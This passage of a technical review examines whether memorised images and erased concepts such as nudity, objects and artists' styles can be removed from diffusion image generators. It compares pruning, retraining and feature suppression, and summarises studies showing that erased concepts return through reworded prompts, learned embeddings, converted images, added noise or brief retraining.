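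Layers that process the picture are more informative about how the model represents the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues found high discrepancy among the activations for different triggers of the same image in every type of layer. But in layers that work directly on image features, such as the query matrices of self-attention, the discrepancy was significantly higher among captions for different images, and this gap widened deeper in the network. The activations are therefore relatively more alike when the model is drawing the same image. Kowalczuk and colleagues regard the gap as expected, because different pictures should produce different activations. However, a partly stable pattern could still exist on the image side, and neither pruning method looks for one.

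Discrepancy is also an indirect test of the locality assumption, which requires a few units to respond every time and allows all the others to vary. A layer with 1,280 activations could have a high discrepancy even if three of its neurons responded identically to every trigger.

### How far the selected weights overlap

The third measurement is closer to what the assumption claims. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran each pruning method separately on the 100 triggers and compared the weights it selected. For two triggers, the overlap is

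$$J(y_i,y_j)=\frac{|W(y_i)\cap W(y_j)|}{|W(y_i)\cup W(y_j)|}$$

where $W(y)$ is the set selected in one layer. The score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Suppose a method selects weights A, B, C and D for the first trigger, B, C and E for the second, and B and D for the third. The first two sets share two weights out of five, so their overlap is $2/5=0.40$. The first and third share two out of four, which gives 0.50, and the second and third share one out of four, which gives 0.25. The average is

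$$\frac{0.40+0.50+0.25}{3}\approx 0.38$$

For Wanda, the average overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. The higher scores are inflated because the overlap counts as 1 when a method selects nothing for either trigger, and NeMo selects no weights in three of its seven layers. It finds most of its neurons in the first layer. With both methods, the selections for one image's triggers overlapped about as much as the selections for different images' captions.

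This comparison between images matters more than the scores themselves. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so a score near 0.5 means that Wanda selects many of the same weights for different images. This is partly because Wanda's scoring favours weights that are large whatever the input. Still, other photographs don't give a clearly different set of weights, as they should if the selected weights were specific to one photograph.

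Chavhan and colleagues had also found that different captions lead to similar selections, which they took as evidence that memorisation is localised. The two findings are compatible, since images could share a set of weights without any image having a set of its own. However, Wanda had already deleted the weights selected with all 500 captions when the searches brought back 72% of the images, so the model can reproduce most of them without any subspace they may share.

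A low average overlap doesn't rule out a core of weights common to every set either. In the example above, weight B is in all three sets, although the average overlap is only 0.38. Counting how often each weight appears across the 100 selections would show whether there is a common core. An essential core is unlikely in the value layers, though, because repeated pruning with NeMo removed one set of neurons after another and never stopped the copying.

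All three measurements concern the inputs and layers that lead to the copying, so they are stronger evidence against a localised trigger than against localised storage. A small group of weights elsewhere could hold a photograph's details and respond to many different signals. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed signs of locality in self-attention or convolutional layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that switching off neurons in convolutional layers didn't reduce memorisation, which is some evidence against locality there.

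### Retraining the whole model

If no small set of weights is specific to an image, a developer can try changing all the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the whole U-Net to generate substitutes with similar content, rather than copies, in response to many triggers for each memorised image. They generated the training substitutes with a NeMo-pruned model and searched for new triggers on every pass through the images. They also trained the U-Net on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities.

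After five passes, only 2% of the images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 were reproducible from optimised embeddings, and 6% in version 2.0. Other methods left far more:

| Method | Reproducible from optimised embeddings |
|---|---|
| ESD | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 97% |
| SISS | 39% |
| Whole-model training on many triggers | 2% |

Concept Ablation and ESD are both concept removal methods, while SISS retrains the model to forget chosen training images. ESD had looked much better in tests with the original captions, which reproduced only 11% of the images.

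The 2% figure depends on how thorough the search is. When Kowalczuk and colleagues started from random points and doubled the number of steps to 100, 29% of the images became reproducible again. Training against the longer search reduced this to 5%.

FID, the usual measure of image quality, improved from 14.44 to 13.61. But the retrained model ranked below the original according to two programs that predict which pictures people prefer, and it followed descriptions of texture less accurately. Another round of training on 80,000 ordinary images closed most of the gap in the preference rankings, after which the model could still reproduce 3% of the memorised images.

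Kowalczuk and colleagues see the success of whole-model training as further evidence against locality. When they tried the same procedure with small LoRA adapters, the images remained recoverable even after 50 passes. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the model and that removing it requires changes throughout.

Neither result supports this conclusion very strongly. The LoRA adapters covered all the fully connected layers, and in one version the convolutional layers too, so they already spread changes through the network and limited only how complex the change to each matrix could be. Their failure suggests that removal needs a complex change, which could still be confined to a few layers.

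The variety of the triggers could instead explain why full training succeeded. SISS also retrains the whole U-Net, but not on these triggers, and it left 39% of the images reproducible, so changing every weight isn't enough. Training only the cross-attention layers, or only the convolutional layers, on the same triggers would show how much of the network has to change.

### From one photograph to a concept

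One reason to apply these results to concepts is that ConceptPrune also uses Wanda's score on the same matrices and relies on prompts that name the target. The memorised-image experiments show that selecting weights this way can fail, because the selected weights can be essential for generating an image from the prompts a developer tried but unnecessary for generating it from other inputs.

A single image should also arguably be the easiest target to localise, because it always looks the same, whereas a concept like "dog" covers many breeds, poses and settings. NeMo's results fit this argument, as partial copies, which vary more, needed a median of 21 neurons instead of four. If pruning can't remove a single image, it seems unlikely to remove a broader concept.

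But a model also learns a concept differently from a photograph. It memorises a photograph from repeated copies, usually with the same caption, and connecting the photograph to anything else doesn't help. It learns about dogs from many different pictures and captions, and has to draw new dogs in new settings. Reusing a few internal features would help with that, so a concept could have a more stable pattern than a photograph despite being broader. SAeUron's butterfly features, which respond to butterflies in any style and against any background, are consistent with this.

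The triggers are another reason for caution. Kowalczuk and colleagues found no relation between them and natural prompts, and a search restricted to real tokens didn't recover any image from the pruned models. Users who can only type prompts may therefore never reach the other activation patterns that produce an image. The results matter more for openly released models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can supply any embedding.

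Kowalczuk and colleagues treat removing a memorised image and removing a concept as different problems. Their measurements would also work for concepts and with natural prompts. A researcher could collect 100 prompts that produce Van Gogh's style, including descriptions that don't name him, and run ConceptPrune on each one. If the selected weights overlapped much more across these prompts than across prompts for a mixture of painters, the style would have a stable pattern, which the memorised photographs apparently lack.

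## Erased concepts that return through other prompts, inputs and sampling

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations directly, but studies of whole concepts mostly count how often a removed concept reappears in generated images. Researchers remove the concept, then change one thing before generating the images. They may reword the prompt, use a different kind of input, change the random noise or briefly retrain the model.

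An erased concept can return for several reasons. The developer may have edited the word "vehicle" without finding anything that all vehicles share, so the edit never affected cars. The concept's activation pattern may change with context, so an edit that works for "bird" fails for "red bird". Or the edit may suppress the pattern but leave the model able to draw the concept when given an input image or retrained slightly.

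### More specific prompts

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing an object also removes more specific versions of it. Their benchmark has 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, which add an optional size, colour and material to its name, from "car" to "small red wooden car". A model that can no longer draw cars should fail to produce one for any of the 64 car prompts.

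Six methods for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 still left the target in 23% to 34% of images, compared with 93% for the unedited model. The methods included ESD, UCE, RECE and MACE. MACE edits cross-attention weights to map a concept to an unrelated one. The target appeared rarely when the prompt was close to the concept's bare name and more often as the prompt moved away from it. In one example, the edited models all stopped drawing a bird for "a bird" but still drew a red bird when asked for one.

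This looks like a pattern that shifts with context. The text encoder gives "bird" a different vector after "red" than it does alone, so an edit fitted to "bird" alone would affect only what the two vectors share. They evidently share a lot, since most of the more specific prompts also stopped producing the concept.

Fixing this with a broader edit is difficult because these edits already damage other objects. After editing, the models drew objects that should have been unaffected in only 53% to 67% of images, down from 92%. With every method, removing "blue couch" also stopped the model from drawing a blue chair.

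Removing a broad class usually had little effect. After "vehicle" was removed, Saha and colleagues prompted the models for cars, buses and other vehicles, with and without attributes. A classifier recognised vehicles in 92% to 95% of the images, compared with 96% for the unedited model. For seven of the 11 classes, the class remained recognisable in more than 80% of images whichever method was used. Recognition fell further for kitchen items, from 95% to between 59% and 66%, and for indoor objects, from 86% to between 57% and 62%.

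For vehicles, the most likely explanation is that the edits did not isolate a pattern to suppress. UCE, for example, alters a concept in proportion to how much its text vector overlaps with the target's, and "vehicle" may overlap little with "bicycle". The model may also have no small set of activations common to bicycles, buses and aeroplanes, since it could learn to draw each without one.

A developer could instead list every version of a concept and remove them all. Saha and colleagues tried this with the 63 variants of "couch" and "teddy bear" that include an attribute. When they removed all the variants at once, the models still drew couches and bear-like toys. Removing them one after another worked much better. None of the models then drew a teddy bear, although the ones edited with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. Part of the improvement could come from accumulated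 damage, since each edit also disturbs other concepts.

### Attributes that move to another object

Removing an object can also leave its attributes behind. Saha and colleagues removed couches from models, gave the models prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", and checked whether the plant turned blue. This happened in 35% of the unedited model's images, because diffusion models often attach attributes to the wrong object. After removal, the rate rose to between 52% and 61%.

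A blue plant violates the suppressibility claim even if the couch is gone. But the plant may turn blue because the prompt still contains the word "blue" and there is no other object left for it to describe, rather than because of how the methods remove the couch. Running the unedited model on a prompt with "blue" but no couch would show how often the plant turns blue for that reason alone.

Saha and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture responds to a word. In an unedited model, attention to "couch" is concentrated on the couch if there is one and spread out if there isn't. In the edited models, however, they found that attention stayed concentrated when the couch was removed and scattered across the background when it survived. Methods that left more targets in the pictures also had more scattered attention.

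If the model draws a couch while attention to "couch" is scattered, the information may be coming from other words or the partly formed picture. That would be a second route of the kind Han and colleagues suspected. However, the evidence is correlational, and many of these methods edit the matrices that produce the attention maps, so the scattering could be a by-product of the edit that plays no role in the couch's return.

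### Descriptions that leave out the name

Prompts like "red bird" still contain the concept's name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of 206 concepts, also tests prompts that leave it out. For each object, ChatGPT wrote synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions. For example, it described a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. People checked that the descriptions matched the concepts.

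The benchmark reports the share of images without the target. For MACE on objects, this falls from 98.6% with the name to 70.5% with long descriptions. Part of the drop has nothing to do with removal, because the unedited model responds differently to descriptions too. The table shows how often the object appeared:

| Model | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
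| Unedited | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

With long descriptions, MACE still prevents about 62% of the appearances that the unedited model would produce, UCE about 66% and ESD about 50%. The edits therefore also block many descriptions, even though the developer supplied only the name. Of the three, MACE is best at blocking names but UCE is best at blocking descriptions, so testing only names would rank them wrongly for a user who describes a dog instead of naming it.

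Some of this success may come from damage to related concepts. After MACE removed an object, the model drew similar objects in 79.4% of images, compared with 94.5% before. If the edit makes the model worse at drawing animals in general, a description of a dog will also produce fewer dogs.

With long descriptions, removal works less well for inappropriate content than for other concepts. In Wei and colleagues' tests on the seven I2P categories, MACE reduced the share of images with such content from 52.9% to 18.6% when the prompt named the category, but only from 39.4% to 34.5% when the prompt was a long description. SAeUron also performed poorly on I2P's abstract categories.

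The results for artists, celebrities and logos are much less informative. Even the unedited model rarely produced the right person from long descriptions of celebrities, and the classifier failed to find the celebrity in 92.5% of its images. A high score after removal is therefore weak evidence that the removal worked.

### Words that suggest the concept

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SELECT* that strongly associated words in a prompt can also reactivate what remains of a removed concept, even if the prompt doesn't describe it. In their example, after "blood" is removed, a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce bloodstains or similar red marks.

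To measure such associations, they used BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words around it. Let $A_{\text{rel}}$ be the average probability that BERT gives to "blood" as the missing word in sentences with related words, and $A_{\text{neu}}$ the average in neutral sentences. The measure is

$$\text{CRR}=\frac{A_{\text{rel}}}{A_{\text{neu}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages were 0.20 and 0.01, the ratio would be about 20. Concepts with higher ratios generally came back more often in the edited model's pictures.

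The ratio reflects how people use words. BERT has no access to the image model's activations, so the ratio can't show that the same activations return. A simpler explanation for the red marks is that the model is drawing the red stain described in the prompt. To tell whether the concept has returned or the model is only following the other words, Zhang and colleagues would need to compare the edited model with one that never learned about blood.

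SELECT uses a similar measure to choose a replacement for the target. It picks a concept in the same category that shares few of the target's associations, such as a dog for a cat, and also protects some closely related concepts. Zhang and colleagues combined it with SPEED, which edits weights with a formula, to remove nine objects and characters. With "ground" as the replacement, a classifier still recognised the target in 35.6% of images from prompts that named it and 44.1% of images from prompts that used synonyms or variants. SELECT reduced these rates to 0.5% and 7.6%.

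Some failures under rewording therefore come from a poor choice of replacement rather than instability in the concept. But the variants were easy, since many contained the concept's name, as in "house cat" and "ripe banana". The result does not show how well SELECT would work on EMMA's long descriptions.

### Is a localised concept easier to remove?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between how localised a concept is and how reliably an edit removes it. They took the original model and swapped in one cross-attention unit at a time from a model that SPEED had edited. For each of the 16 units, they measured how much the swap reduced the model's response to the target. Dividing each reduction by the total gives unit $u$ a share $p(u)$, and the spread of the shares is

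$$D=\frac{1}{16}\exp\Big(-\sum_u p(u)\ln p(u)\Big)$$

$D$ would be $1/16$ if one unit accounted for the whole effect and 1 if all 16 contributed equally. It averaged 0.23 for celebrities, 0.63 for objects and 0.66 for artists' styles, which correspond to about 4, 10 and 11 equally important units. The top unit accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 24% for styles.

Celebrities also appeared much easier to remove than objects or styles, but the scores seem to be on different scales. Across seven kinds of replacement, the edited models kept an average of 7% of their original response to celebrities, compared with 81% for objects and 86% for styles. The published averages imply an original response of about 0.95 for celebrities, which looks like a face detector's success rate, and about 0.3 for objects and styles, which looks like a CLIP similarity. CLIP similarity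 stays well above zero even for unrelated pictures, so an object could be gone even when 81% of the response remains. The same problem affects the comparison of spreads.

Comparisons within a category avoid this problem. In these comparisons, concepts with more widely spread effects kept more of their response after editing, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.41. This modestly supports the idea that localised concepts are easier to remove. However, the swaps show where SPEED's edit takes effect, which may differ from where the model represents the concept.

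### Learned embeddings and image inputs

Users of image generators can start from inputs other than a written prompt. Some tools learn a new text vector, or embedding, from example pictures, so that a user can ask for a particular dog or chair. Editing programs convert an existing picture into the noise from which the model would redraw it. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of input against the erasure methods ESD, UCE and Receler. Receler trains small added modules against prompts designed to recover the erased concept.

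Researchers removed ten kinds of animal and vehicle from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often the target appeared. The unedited model generated the target for 96.1% of plain prompts.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimised prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
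| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture converted by the original model, no prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture converted by the edited model, no prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training protects it against optimised prompts but not against converted pictures, so robustness to one kind of input is poor evidence of robustness to another.

Embeddings learned on the original model give the clearest evidence of a pattern that the edits don't fully cover. They represent the target to the original model without using its name, and ESD and UCE suppress them less well than they suppress the name. Embeddings learned on the edited model are harder to interpret, because the search for an embedding can adapt to the model's remaining abilities. For example, it might use other vehicles to assemble something that passes for a truck.

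Noise made from a picture of an object contains information about that object, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. Converting a picture to noise runs the denoising calculation backwards, so running that calculation forwards should roughly restore the picture. Even a model that had never learned about aeroplanes might return much of an aeroplane from this noise. Without a test on such a model, rates above 90% are better evidence of how much information the input contains than of what the model retains.

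In the edited models, the object came back most often with an empty prompt and less often when the prompt named it. In an ordinary model, naming the object should make it more likely to appear. Here the name apparently triggers the edit, which steers the picture away from the object, while an empty prompt leaves much of the edit unused. Without the name, the image network can still complete the object.

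Weng and colleagues also propose a run-time defence, IRECE. At one denoising step, it uses cross-attention to find the regions linked to the target's name and replaces them with random noise. For pictures converted by the edited model with no prompt, IRECE reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% with ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% with UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% with Receler. Like patch replacement, it overwrites the object instead of reversing a feature.

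According to the published algorithm, the attention maps in this test come from the edited model. If so, that model still connects the target's name to the right part of the picture after removal, which would be more direct evidence of remaining knowledge than the reappearance rates.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways removal could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept but leaves it able to draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely wherever the model starts, though the prompt may still guide the model in the same direction as before. A model that avoids dogs should still draw them if something else guides it towards them, while a model that has lost the ability should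 draw the nearest thing it still can.

They applied seven removal methods to ten objects and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD, UCE and RECE, they tested three methods they expected to be more destructive. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at generating the target concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to be better at generating it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that recover the concept and trains the model against them.

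The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target concept under several tests, which Lu and colleagues call probes, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts. In the third column, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the remaining 40.

| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Started by original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
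|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods seem to work with plain prompts, but the other tests separate UCE, RECE and ESD from the rest, which supports the distinction between avoidance and destruction. These tests also provide a partial control for the experiments of Weng and colleagues. Learned embeddings rarely recovered the target after gradient ascent, so searching for an embedding can't make every model draw every object.

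The most resistant models are also the most damaged. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognised only about half of the images of unrelated concepts, so some of the resistance may come from worse image generation overall. But this damage can't explain all of it, because after gradient ascent the target appeared in only 0.6% of images from learned embeddings, compared with about half for unrelated concepts.

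In another experiment, as the edits grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector method usually settled on one replacement for the target, as the destruction model predicts. With ESD, the replacements were more varied and resembled images generated without a prompt. Lu and colleagues caution that a model that merely avoids a concept can also settle on one replacement, so this is a weaker test than trying to recover the target.

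Models that resist learned embeddings can still produce erased concepts in other ways. STEREO resists optimised prompts and learned embeddings well, but the target returned in 21.2% of images when the original model ran the first ten denoising steps. Learned embeddings rarely recovered the task vector model's targets, but the model could still recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

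### Changing only the noise

The extra-noise probe most closely matches Han and colleagues' objection about sampling. It leaves the edited weights and the prompt unchanged but adds random noise to the image after each denoising step. Lu and colleagues expected this noise to push the image off the path that avoids the erased concept, perhaps into a state from which the model would generate that concept.

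In one example, adding noise brought back a church with the same prompt and seed for which learned embeddings and optimised prompts had failed. The text vectors don't change in this test, so the explanation must involve the image network. The target may shift to activations that the edit doesn't affect, or the edit may be too weak to suppress the concept once the picture already looks a little like a church. Churches are also unusually easy to bring back, since a building needs only a few details to look like one.

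The average rates overstate what noise does to a typical picture. Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the target. They used seven noise levels. Suppose that they kept the best of seven independent runs and that noise had no effect at all. With UCE, where the target appears in 4.4% of ordinary pictures, the chance of at least one success would be

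$$1-(1-0.044)^7\approx 27\%$$

This is more than the measured 21.9%, so selection alone could account for UCE's result. For ESD-u, the same calculation gives only about 7%, compared with the measured 27.7%, so the noise probably makes a difference there.

The choice of ordinary sampler may also affect whether an erased concept returns. The models' standard sampler adds no noise after the start, and with it the edited models produce the target close to 0% of the time. With DDPM, a common sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, a classifier recognised the target in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. If Lu and colleagues selected the best of several pictures here as well, the rates for single pictures would be lower. Still, a developer who tests a removal with only one sampler could miss failures that occur with another.

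### Recovery after brief retraining

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief retraining would restore removed concepts. They used ESD and UCE to remove ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the edited models either on a few pictures of the removed concept or with ESD's training target reversed, so that training strengthened the concept.

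| Removal method | Before removal | After removal | Retrained on examples | Retrained with reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

The percentages are the average share of object images in which a classifier recognised the target. The retraining for one object took Liu and Zhang less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. They conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without removing the model's ability to draw them.

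Rapid recovery fits this conclusion, but the method of retraining on example pictures is meant to teach models things they have never drawn. It might teach parachutes almost as quickly to a model that never knew them. Liu and Zhang don't compare the edited models with such a model, so we can't tell from the speed of recovery how much the retraining restored and how much it taught from scratch.

Some results suggest that retraining on examples taught the model the concept rather than reviving a dormant ability. After ESD removed Caravaggio's style, retraining raised the CLIP score from 0.099 to 0.971, more than four times the original model's 0.226. A dormant ability shouldn't return that much stronger. Retraining also reduced the share of images with recognisable golf balls, from 68.5% after UCE to 15.0%.

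The reversed ESD method needs no example pictures, so it seems to be a better test of what the model already contains. Liu and Zhang say the method uses signals inside the edited model, but its formula takes the training target from a model denoted by the same symbol as the original weights. If the target comes from the original model, training could reintroduce the concept into the edited model, and the near-perfect recovery after ESD would be much weaker evidence that the concept had remained there.

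### What carries over to sparse features

All six studies tested methods that edit weights or add trained modules. None tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia or any other method that suppresses SAE features while the model generates an image. The recovery rates they report therefore apply directly to ESD, UCE and similar edits, and only by analogy to feature suppression.

The analogy is weakest for inputs without words. An empty prompt gives UCE and GrOCE little or nothing to remove, whereas SAeUron could still detect an aeroplane in a converted picture. Reversing the aeroplane's features might not remove it, though, because the input already fixes much of the picture.

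SAeUron might also block a concept that is described but not named more easily than a method that edits the name. Its features respond to what is in the picture, so they could detect a butterfly even if the prompt never uses the word. The low count of exposed body parts on I2P's varied prompts supports this for nudity. Broad classes would probably remain difficult, since a developer might need separate features for bicycles, buses and aeroplanes, and reversing more features risks more damage.

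Of the tests in this group, the SAE methods have results only for optimised inputs, where SAeUron and SAEmnesia both did badly on objects. Retraining matters less for these methods, because anyone who can retrain the model can simply detach the SAE.

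## Which layer and which denoising step: transformers and video models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, in which the prompt enters a U-Net through 16 cross-attention layers. Newer image and video generators replace the U-Net with a transformer and often use a different text encoder. Unless a concept appears at the same layer and denoising step across models, developers will have to search for it again in each new generator.

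### Editing some layers more than others

Researchers often assume that the U-Net's shallow layers, near the input, handle edges and textures common to many pictures, while deeper layers represent particular concepts. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a removal method on this view, which it takes from earlier studies, including *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu and colleagues, 2024).

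Like UCE, HOSE rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention with a formula. It restricts the change to directions that other concepts hardly use. The program collects the text vectors of ordinary captions in a matrix $C_P$ and computes

$$C_PC_P^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad P=U_{<\varepsilon}U_{<\varepsilon}^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues in $\Lambda$ measure how strongly the captions use each one. $P$ keeps only the directions whose eigenvalue is less than $\varepsilon$ times the largest. Raising $\varepsilon$ lets the edit use more directions, so it removes more of the target but protects less of everything else.

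To remove nudity and violence, Wei and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 in the five shallowest layers, 0.06 in the next and 0.2 in the deep ones. The four layers nearest the output also get the strict value of 0.05, so the program can edit more freely only in six layers around the middle of the network. These six include SAeUron's two blocks, up.1.1 and up.1.2. For Van Gogh's style, the contrast is much larger, with 0.001 in the shallow layers and 0.16 in the deep ones. The thresholds for the two targets aren't directly comparable, because the captions to protect also differ.

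The table shows what the grouping achieves for nudity on the I2P prompts, with image quality measured on everyday captions:

| Threshold | Exposed body parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 560 | 26.38 | 32.57 |
| Strict in every layer | 178 | 26.20 | 31.26 |
| Loose in every layer | 54 | 25.25 | 40.28 |
| Chosen separately for each layer | 139 | 26.18 | 34.82 |
| Three groups of layers | 116 | 26.12 | 34.87 |

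A version without the grouping left 109 body parts, slightly fewer than with three groups, but its FID was 37.82, about three points worse. Choosing layers therefore usefully improves the trade-off, but this result doesn't show that nudity is located in the deep layers. Wei and colleagues don't report a run that edits only those layers, so the other ten could contribute a lot.

Tests with optimised prompts suggest that the shallow layers also help produce nudity. HOSE left fewer body parts than any competing method on prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a program that searches for harmless-looking wording (19, compared with 26 for RECE). On P4D's prompts, RECE did better, leaving 14 compared with 19 for HOSE. Wei and colleagues suspect that P4D rebuilds nudity from low-level features in the shallow layers, which HOSE is designed to protect. If so, protecting those layers leaves a second way to produce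 the concept.

### When the prompt supplies the concept

A concept could also have a characteristic time. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, measured this for 36 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used pairs of prompts such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman". At each of 30 denoising steps, their program compares what cross-attention adds to the picture for the two prompts, averages the difference over the picture and splits it into a set of directions. The concept's energy at step $t$ is

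$$E_c(t)=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i(t)^2}$$

where $\delta_i(t)$ is the size of the difference along direction $i$, averaged over six pairs of prompts.

The energy fades at different rates for different kinds of concept. The table gives the average step by which each kind has reached 50% and 90% of its total energy. Sensitive content covers nudity, gore, drug use and similar targets.

| Kind of concept | Half, SD 1.4 | 90%, SD 1.4 | Half, SDXL | 90%, SDXL |
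|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 4.2 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Objects | 6.3 | 18.1 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Styles | 8.7 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 23.2 |

The order is the same in both models, and it fits SAeUron's finding that style features become informative later than object features. But the halfway points of neighbouring groups are only two or three steps apart, with standard errors of about one step, and even styles receive half their energy in the first third of the run. Both models are U-Nets, so their agreement is only weak evidence that transformers follow the same order.

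The energy measures what the prompt adds at each step, not what the picture contains. By step 20, the prompt adds little nudity because the nude figure is already there.

Bandara and colleagues also measured how much of the energy comes from each of the model's 128 cross-attention heads, which compute attention separately within each layer. The five most active heads supplied 23.0% of the energy for sensitive content, 22.3% for objects and 18.0% for styles. Five average heads would supply 3.9%, so the activity is concentrated, but the other 123 still supplied more than three quarters of it. Heads in the middle block contribute the most for sensitive content and objects, while styles also depend on later blocks.

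### Intervening at only some steps

To test whether timing matters for removal, Bandara and colleagues applied an existing method, Spectral Nullification, during only part of the run. This method cancels a fixed fifth of the directions through which cross-attention passes information from the text to the picture. The target was nudity and the prompts came from P4D:

| Steps with suppression | Share of concept energy | Prompts that still produce nudity | CLIP score |
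|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.76% | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 43% | 37.85% | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 23% | 57.64% | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 22% | 63.18% | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 12% | 67.43% | 31.12 |
| All | 100% | 18.54% | 30.64 |

The first five steps account for most of the removal and almost none of the damage, while the last ten do the reverse. This is stronger evidence than the energy curves because it comes from an intervention. The later steps still contribute to the removal, since the reductions from suppressing nudity in each of the four windows add up to about 53 percentage points, close to the 51 from suppressing it at every step.

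Bandara and colleagues then derived how strongly to suppress at each step. Let $s_t$ be the strength, from 0 to 1, $c_t$ the size of the concept's part of the signal, and $g$ the size of the other content that the same directions carry, which they found to be nearly constant. The problem is to minimise

$$\sum_t s_t^2\,g^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_t s_t\,c_t\ge R$$

where $R$ is the amount of removal the developer needs. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $s_t=\lambda c_t/(2g^2)$, so the best strength is proportional to the concept's activity.

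Suppose the activity is 4 at an early step and 1 at a late one, with $g=1$ and $R=2.5$. Suppressing both steps by half meets the target with a penalty of $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$. Suppressing each step in proportion to its activity, by 0.59 at the early step and 0.15 at the late one, removes the same amount with a penalty of 0.37.

Their method, TASN, follows this schedule, using the measured energy in place of $c_t$. At each step it also skips directions less than a tenth as active as the strongest one. With 39% as much total suppression as Spectral Nullification, TASN reduced the share of P4D prompts that produced nudity to 10.93%, with a CLIP score of 31.37. When Bandara and colleagues limited Spectral Nullification to a similar amount of total suppression by using fewer directions at every step, 43.27% of the prompts still produced nudity.

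The derivation explains why TASN does less damage than full Spectral Nullification, but not why it removes more nudity. TASN suppresses a subset of the same directions, and none of them more strongly, so by its theory it should remove no more nudity. Something other than the total amount of removed signal must matter, perhaps the distortion that constant suppression causes in later steps.

Two retraining methods also target particular denoising steps. SDErasure, by Miao and colleagues (2026), uses a diffusion classifier to find the steps that matter most for the target concept, then retrains the model at those steps. The classifier identifies concepts from the generator's own noise predictions. ANT leaves the model's behaviour in the early steps intact and reverses the guidance in the middle and late ones, almost the opposite of TASN's schedule. In tests by Bandara and colleagues, 17.68%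 of the P4D prompts still produced nudity after SDErasure, 32.46% after ANT and 50.24% after ESD. SDErasure did worse against Ring-A-Bell, with 66% to 77% of the prompts succeeding.

These results don't show which timing is better for retraining, because the methods differ in much more than timing. ANT's timing also has a rationale, because the early steps determine the layout, which a developer usually wants to keep. When the target is a style, a late intervention could preserve the layout and still remove much of the style. TASN left styles recognisable in 41.2% of images, compared with 25.6% for sensitive content.

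### What changes in a transformer

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a model with 12 billion parameters, divide the compressed picture into small patches and process the patches and the prompt together. In a joint attention block, with $c$ for the text vectors and $f$ for the image vectors,

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}cW_Q^{c}\\fW_Q^{f}\end{bmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}cW_K^{c}\\fW_K^{f}\end{bmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{bmatrix}cW_V^{c}\\fW_V^{f}\end{bmatrix}$$

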